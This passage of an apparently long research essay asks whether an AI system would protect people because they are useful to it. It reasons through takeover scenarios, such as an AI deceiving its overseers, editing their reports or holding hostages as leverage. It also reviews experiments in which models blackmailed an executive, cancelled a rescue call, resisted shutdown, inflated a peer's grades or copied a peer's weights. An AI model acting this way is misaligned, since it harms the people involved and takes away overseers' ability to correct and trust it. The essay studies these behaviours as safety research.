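With these figures, the system does best by leaving the town free. People who can travel, argue and choose their own problems do better work, and that improvement is worth the extra risk. If all the risks double but the engineers are as productive as before, the net values become 2, 3, 0 and 3.2, and the system does best by keeping only a tenth of the engineers.

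Confinement would suit work that needs skill but little contact with the outside world. The engineers might have good food, doctors and working fire doors, but never be able to leave. Forced labour comes last in the table because people who work under threat hide what they know and break things. It would work better in jobs where a guard can easily see whether the work has been done, such as carrying ore, than in finding hidden faults, because an engineer can always claim not to have found one.

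A system might keep a small group of people even if it had no work for them. *Message to Any Future AI* gives any AI that reads it around 40 reasons to spare humanity. Most are modelled on Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of an enormous gain justifies a small sacrifice. One is that people are worth more alive than as a source of atoms, since the AI might later discover something that changes its understanding of the world. That is a sensible reason not to destroy the last humans but, as with the complexity argument, the system could keep a small sample and leave everyone else unprotected.

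The system might also control people to stop them from harming one another. A war could destroy its chip factories, so it would have reason to disarm both sides. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has discussed building an "AI Nanny", with powers of surveillance and policing, to keep humanity safe from itself. A system with goals of its own could also use such powers to protect itself, since cameras that find people planning a massacre can also find people planning to shut the system down.

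A system that really cared about human welfare might still take control, as Clark points out. Its goal would rule out killing humanity, but its overseers are a tiny part of humanity. Suppose 200 people hold the veto, and the system adds up the welfare of eight billion people. Even if deceiving the overseers wiped out all their welfare, the total would fall by only one part in 40 million. A plan that the overseers would have blocked would more than make up for that loss if it raised everyone's welfare by one part in a million.

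The calculation gives a different result if the system treats deceiving anyone as forbidden, or if it counts the loss of human control as a harm to all eight billion people. But most people can live well without using the switch, so a system trained on ordinary measures of welfare might not learn either rule.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether people still have control of an AI system. Suppose overseers watch a system for ten years and never use its off switch. They still have control if they see accurately what the system does and choose to leave it running. But if the system has been editing the reports they read, they have lost control, even though the switch still works.

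### Who would be left out

A system that ranked people by usefulness would protect them very unevenly. A worker who does essential work may still get little protection if they are easy to replace. Suppose a guard rail would take 2 units of resources and prevent one death, while training a replacement worker would take 1. If the death would not affect output in any other way, a system that optimizes only for output won't install the rail.

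Usefulness also gives little protection to the people who hold the veto. An AI system would lose the repairs, power and parts that billions of people provide if it removed humanity, but very little of that if it locked out 200 overseers. It could therefore depend completely on human labour and still have good reason to act against the few people able to stop it.

Children are useful only to a system that plans far enough ahead. Suppose raising a child takes 2 units of resources a year for 18 years, and the child then produces a surplus of 3 units a year for 40 years. Raising the child uses 36 units and yields 120. But if the system expects robots to take over all human work in 20 years, a child born now would work for only two years and yield 6. Adults already working would still produce a surplus of 3 units a year until the robots took over. The system would therefore have reason to stop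 raising children long before it had reason to stop protecting working adults.

Old people have usually done most of the work they will ever do, and an AI system can't increase that past work by protecting them now. It might still look after them to reassure younger workers that they too would have a comfortable old age, but it would have this reason only while it needed workers who believed that. Similarly, the system might protect people with severe disabilities only if someone whose work it needed cared about them.

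Being valuable to the system would also have drawbacks. Suppose it expects an engineer to produce another 90 units of work, and nobody could replace her. If she goes climbing every year with a 1% risk of death, each trip reduces her expected output by 0.9 units. The system would count her enjoyment only if it improved her work or kept her from leaving, so it might well forbid the trip. It might also discourage her from having children, retiring early or moving to a job that matters more to her. If anyone could replace her, the system would have no such reason to stop her from climbing, but it would also have no reason to rescue her if she fell.

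### People as bargaining leverage

Some people who produce nothing could be useful to an AI system because others care about them. Suppose an operator knows a password worth 40 units to the system and would give it up to save her father's life. Keeping him alive takes 1 unit, so the system has reason to protect him. It also has reason to keep him in enough danger that she keeps worrying. Once she hands over the password, he is worth nothing to the system unless she has something else to give.

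The system could use kindness in the same way. It might run an excellent hospital that made its engineers' families healthier than they had ever been. The engineers would then hesitate to strike, because the system could close the hospital. People with no relatives or friends among the engineers might never be admitted.

Refusing to give in would protect some people and endanger others. If the operator could convince the system in advance that she would not give in to any threat, the system would gain nothing by seizing her father. But if it had already seized him, her refusal would remove its reason to keep him alive.

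The EA Foundation, in a research agenda on powerful AI, expects advanced systems to differ from people in how well they can make credible commitments, model other agents and modify themselves. Each ability could make hostages more useful. A system that understood the operator well could predict whether she would give in, and one that could commit itself to a threat could make her believe it. The same abilities could also prevent harm by helping the system make a believable promise to let the father go. The foundation also warns that the losses from failed bargains may grow as the parties become more capable.

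An AI system could also use people as leverage over another AI system. If one system cared about people and a rival did not, the rival could demand computers or territory in return for not harming people. The rival would then have reason to keep people alive even if it had no use for their work, and the more the first system cared about them, the more the rival could demand.

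## Evidence from current AI systems

Seeing a language model protect someone doesn't show why it did so. Suppose a model that monitors an office's alarms warns a technician about a fire. It might need her to finish a job, which would make the warning instrumental protection. But developers train models to help people and avoid harming them, so it might have warned her even if it didn't need her. It might also be imitating the human writing it learned from, in which a character who notices a fire usually raises the alarm. Or it might recognise the situation as a safety test and do what it expects the testers to want. Most experiments on current systems weren't designed to separate these explanations, but they provide some evidence on each link of the hypothesis.

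### Tracking what people believe and can do

A system that protects people because they are useful has to represent them as agents with beliefs and abilities. Psychologists test for this with false-belief stories. For example, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, and Ben moves them to a shelf. Anyone tracking Anna's beliefs will expect her to look in the drawer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the leading models match humans on many such tests, but that small changes to a test's format can make them fail. The models can also predict what a person believes and then fail to act on that prediction. A model with this weakness might correctly state that a technician hasn't heard the alarm, yet send her a message that assumes she has.

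A model could pass these tests by imitating the false-belief stories in its training data, so researchers have also examined models' internal activity. In a 2024 experiment that the survey describes, they trained probes (simple classifiers that read information from this activity) on two small models. The models' activity distinguished what a character believed from what a reader of the whole story knew.

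Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found how models keep such beliefs separate. In their stories, two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without knowing what the other has done. When asked what a character believes, the model first looks up an internal label for the right state, then uses the label to retrieve the state itself. If one character can see the other, the model does a further lookup to add what the observing character saw. This process is more than repeating familiar answers, but according to the survey, models' representations of other people's beliefs change with the wording of the prompt, even where the wording shouldn't matter.

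Whether someone is useful depends more on their abilities than on their beliefs about where an object is. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025) tested how four models judged people's competence and willingness in five dialogues. GPT-4o came closest to the correct answers, while Llama 3.3 consistently did badly at assessing competence and reliability for complex tasks. Five dialogues is a very small sample, and all four models are now old.

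Newer agents with real tools also make basic mistakes about other people and themselves. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that could send email, run commands and manage files. They did not reliably keep track of who could see which channel, and they took irreversible actions without recognising that a task was beyond them. A system that overrates its own competence will also underrate its need for the people it relies on. It could know what a technician does and still wrongly conclude that it could do the work itself.

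### Estimating usefulness and acting on it

*SearchSwarm* (2026) trained a language model to delegate parts of long research tasks to separate copies of itself. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it helps to have copies do some of the work and return condensed results. To delegate, the model has to estimate what a copy can contribute and decide when to use one, how much to hand over and what information to include. But it can start another copy at any time, so losing one barely affects it, and it has no reason to protect a copy, however much work that copy does.

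People are harder to replace than copies of an AI system, and AI agents have already used paid human help. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Staff from a partner company, Andon Labs, restocked the shelves for a fee. Claude once hallucinated a conversation about restocking with an employee who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claude threatened to look for another restocking service. Claude was probably imitating an annoyed customer more than estimating what the staff were worth, but one wouldn't expect a system trying to keep its helpers to threaten to replace them.

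A system also has to value helpers as means to something else. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models value things this way. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred and used its answers to fit a utility to each outcome. The test used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states that could lead to either of two end states. Suppose a model gives the good end state a utility of 10 and the bad one 0, and one starting state has a 70% chance of ending well while the other has a 20% chance. If the model values the starting states only as means to the end states, they should have utilities of 7 and 2.

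Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. The fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the models' answers reflected information about real causes and effects. But this evidence consists of answers to questions. A model could learn from human writing that a working fire alarm is valuable because it prevents deaths, and answer accordingly, without needing the alarm for any goal of its own.

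In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic office tasks at a computer terminal, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a budget shortfall was about to slow down a cloud service. The agent could request an extension or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers ran each task in eight versions, varying, among other things, whether the shortcut was permitted and whether it helped.

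Models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. In the comparison most relevant to the hypothesis, both versions permitted the shortcut, and models took it in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task and about 0.5% when it didn't. When a forbidden shortcut was the only way to finish, the rate rose from 1.9% to 17.6%. Telling models that the task was critical made no difference.

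These results are good evidence that usefulness affects what current agents do, even in ordinary-looking work. They don't show that the agents have goals of their own, because developers train models to complete users' tasks, and this might teach them to use whatever helps. The researchers also point out that behaviour alone does not reveal a motive. Awareness of being tested probably wasn't a large factor, since only 11 transcripts contained clear signs of it, though a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. The shortcuts involved money, accounts and shutdown controls, so the tasks did not test whether an agent would protect a useful person.

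### Protecting other AI systems

In another set of experiments, models did protect other AI models without being asked to. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down*, describes how researchers at two Californian universities gave seven leading models jobs at OpenBrain, a fictional AI company. Each model had to grade another model's work or manage the files containing its weights, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. In a significant share of runs, all seven models protected the other model by inflating its grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights elsewhere, which the researchers call peer-preservation.

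Some of the rates were very high. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of runs in which it had worked well with the other model, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro also often did so when the researchers ran it in software that companies use for real agents.

The models could save their peers only by doing the assigned task badly, so the peers' usefulness to that task can't explain why the models saved them. A data-centre system that protects a pump to finish a project would not abandon the project to save the pump. Usefulness could explain the behaviour only if the models had some other goal that their peers could serve. Yang also notes in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* that models often protect one another without any explicit incentive.

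The differences between peers are harder to interpret. Models protected trusted collaborators much more than peers that had been uncooperative or hostile, as one would expect if they valued future help. But all seven models protected even the uncooperative peers to some degree. People in stories also stand by colleagues they get on with, so a model that imitated those stories would show the same preference without estimating anyone's usefulness.

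The models' explanations mostly sound like loyalty or ethics. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its shutdown would leave the other model without a partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do work that would lead to a peer's shutdown, calling it unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. This could be a trained concern about harm to people, extended to software. Such statements are weak evidence of what caused the behavior, since models also learn from human writing how people justify themselves.

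Dawn Song, who led the research, said her team didn't know why the models did it. The team's possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a genuine motive to preserve other models. Role-playing is a little more plausible because OpenBrain is also the fictional developer in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about misaligned AI. If the cause is trained concern about harm, models might also protect people, whether or not they are useful, but a preference for other AI systems might lead models to protect those systems at people's expense.

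### When a person threatens the system

The best-known evidence against expecting protection comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025, which Salib (2025) describes in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. The researchers had 16 models from several companies handle email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, emails the model read showed that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The model could threaten to reveal the affair. The researchers had also written emails to rule out gentler options, including some from colleagues who had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind.

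Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. The models cancelled it in about 60% of runs on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

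The scenario gave the models much to gain from stopping Kyle, and none of their work depended on him, so the results don't show that models would let a useful person die. They do show that many models in 2025 had no habit of protecting people strong enough to hold when it conflicted with their goals or continued operation. In the control runs, where the models faced no threat of replacement, none of them blackmailed anyone.

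Some details don't fit a purely instrumental explanation. Rates stayed high even in versions where the replacement would share the model's goals. A system that cared only about a project should accept a successor that would finish it just as well. Claude Opus 4 wrote that it couldn't verify the claim about shared goals, which would be a good instrumental reason to resist, but it might also have been imitating suspicious AIs in fiction.

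Critics object that the scenarios are too artificial to tell us much. An AI would rarely be in charge of rescuing a dying executive who had just scheduled its deletion. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, notes that Anthropic had not observed such behaviour in real use. Models that suspected a test behaved better, and Salib infers that they might behave worse in real deployments. That is possible, but a model can also treat a scenario as fiction without suspecting a safety test, and behave badly because that seems to fit the story.

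Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4's misbehavior in a blackmail scenario was largely due to its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and hardly covered agents with tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing and continued a dramatic story about an AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

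Training greatly reduced the misbehaviour without changing the scenario's incentives. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on a large set of documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AI systems, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on thousands of examples of Claude resisting similar temptations, but its average misbehaviour rate on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave good ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Kyle posed the same threat before and after training, so the change in behaviour must have come from what the model had learned about how to respond.

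Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test (The Next Web, 2026). However, Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more than later models in situations unlike its training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures in the leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A zero on the blackmail test is therefore weak evidence about how a model would treat people in other circumstances.

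Rates are much lower in less dramatic experiments. In a March 2026 study of four realistic settings, Jannes Elstner and his co-authors gave agents opportunities to scheme for self-preservation, resources or the protection of their goals. The agents almost never did so, with the only exception being Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 3% in one setting. Prompts written to encourage agency and strong pursuit of goals could produce high rates of scheming, but prompts from real agent software rarely did. Prompt wording may therefore explain many earlier results, though Song says her team's prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task.

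### Tests of survival

If a system's goal is to keep running, it has a reason to protect whoever maintains it, so evidence of self-preservation is relevant to the hypothesis even when a test puts nobody in danger. Chin reviews tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models solved mathematics problems after a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow it. Models resisted more when informed that they would never run again. Grok 4 interfered about 90% of the time even with a strengthened instruction to allow shutdown.

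The fall from 79 to 7 shows how much a model's resistance depends on what it thinks its user wants. Someone who has asked for the answers to several problems might want the model to get past an obstacle. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis that attributes much of the resistance to ambiguous instructions. Ambiguity doesn't explain Grok 4's persistence well, but Grok 4 was also still trying to finish a task. In a later test, Palisade's researchers found some resistance in a robot too.

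Knowing of another model may make self-preservation stronger. In the peer-preservation experiments, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in an average of 31% of runs when it knew of a peer, and in 1% otherwise. The model seems to preserve itself to help the peer at least as much as it uses the peer to preserve itself. The hypothesis instead predicts that a system would protect others because it needs them to survive or succeed.

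These models resisted an immediate threat to themselves, which requires much less planning than protecting a technician whose next repair is weeks away. None of them depended on a person to keep its hardware running during the test, so none had to look after a maintainer to avoid shutting down soon.

### How models rank lives

The last link predicts that a system will give more protection to people who contribute more. Mazeika and colleagues measured how models trade some people's lives against others' by fitting a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

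U(N) = a ln N + b

Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and so do ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. This exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life is roughly what the researchers found for GPT-4o. They also found that it ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives and Chinese lives above American ones, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

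Usefulness to GPT-4o is a poor explanation for this ranking. A system that ranked countries by how much their people contribute to its operation would probably put the United States near the top, because OpenAI, which built GPT-4o and decides whether to keep running it, is an American company. GPT-4o's preference for its own wellbeing might be self-interest, or the model might be imitating an AI character who thinks highly of itself.

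The ranking may also depend heavily on the researchers' method, which forced the models to choose one option or the other. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o a neutral option, and it consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality. The model may still have a preference, since it might have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer. But a ranking that disappears when a system can decline to rank may be a poor guide to whom that system would rescue.

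The setting also affects the choices models make. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The models' ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed broadly the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. On the curve above, a shift of only 0.9 in b produces a change that large, so modest changes in preference can look like large changes in how many lives are worth one. Choices about harm and self-preservation were among the most sensitive to the setting.

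It is still unclear whether models favour people for their status or for their abilities. Nationality is a poor guide to either, since a rich country contains people of every status and skill level. Trhlik and colleagues also had models compare countries on subjective matters such as culture and "vibes". An earlier audit had found that a small OpenAI model preferred affluent, mostly Western places. But Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned the other way on these questions, and all five models moved towards poorer countries when writing a video script. A fixed preference for wealth or status would not produce this pattern.

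*Moral Machine* experiments can separate some of these factors. In each scenario, a model chooses whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 10,000 such scenarios that vary nine factors, including age, social status and physical fitness. Researchers can change one factor and hold the others constant to measure how much social status, for example, affects whom a model saves. But a high-status pedestrian isn't necessarily useful to the model. A scenario in which one pedestrian is the only engineer who can repair the model's servers would come closer to testing the hypothesis, though the choice would still be hypothetical.

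### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test directly for instrumental protection by varying how useful and how replaceable a person is while keeping the harm to that person the same. Suppose an agent is cataloguing photographs and learns from the staff rota that a technician is about to work a third consecutive night beside live electrical equipment. It can get the shift changed, but this would use an hour of its limited computing time. In half the runs, the technician still has to repair a scanner that the agent needs. In the other half, the scanning is finished. In half the runs in each group, an equally good technician is ready to take over.

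The invented figures below are the percentage of runs in which the agent would get the shift changed under different explanations.

| The technician | Only usefulness matters | Only the harm matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed, with no substitute | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Needed, with a substitute ready | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| No longer needed, with no substitute | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| No longer needed, with a substitute ready | 10% | 80% | 80% |

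If the agent protects the technician because she is useful to it, protection should be high only when it needs her and nobody else can do the work. An agent that was simply kind would help equally often in every version. An agent loyal to a familiar colleague might help her more than a stranger, so the agent should have the same history with her in all four versions. If protection is instrumental, being needed should increase it more when the technician has no substitute.

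The task should be trivial, such as cataloguing photographs, so that failure would do little harm, because a person's usefulness can itself matter morally. If the agent were running a hospital's computers, losing the only technician might harm patients, so an agent that cared about people would protect her more than someone easy to replace.

The danger should also be fairly mild, such as a tiring shift. Many models would probably rescue anyone from a burning building, and if they did so in every run, usefulness could not raise the rate further. Even with a mild danger, the researchers would need about 200 runs in each version to distinguish a rate of 80% from one of 90% by the usual statistical standards, and more than 400 to distinguish 90% from 95%.

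Further versions of the experiment would help rule out other causes. The researchers could leave the facts about the technician's work in ordinary files for the agent to find, because a prompt that stressed her importance would invite it to act out a rescue. They could replace the technician with a machine that does the same repair, to see whether the agent considers usefulness when no person's welfare is involved. They could also make some versions look more like a test, and if that changed how often the agent helped, awareness of testing would be part of the explanation.

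Even if the result is positive, an agent trained to be helpful might be protecting the technician because its user wants the photographs catalogued. That protection would be instrumental, but it would serve a goal the user had supplied. To test for this, researchers could have the user cancel the project before the shift starts. If the technician's usefulness to the project then no longer affected whether the agent protected her, the agent had probably been protecting her for the user's sake. Researchers could also assign very different projects and check whether the effect appears for most of them, as a claim about convergence would require.

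Existing experiments come close to parts of this design. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues held permission fixed and varied whether a shortcut was useful, but their agents had no person to protect. The peer-preservation researchers varied how well two models had worked together, which changes both trust and expected usefulness. In April 2026, Song said that her team had not yet studied whether models would scheme to stop human employees from losing their jobs. Such a study would replace the peer model with a person, but testing the hypothesis would also require varying whether the model needed the employee's work and whether anyone else could do it.
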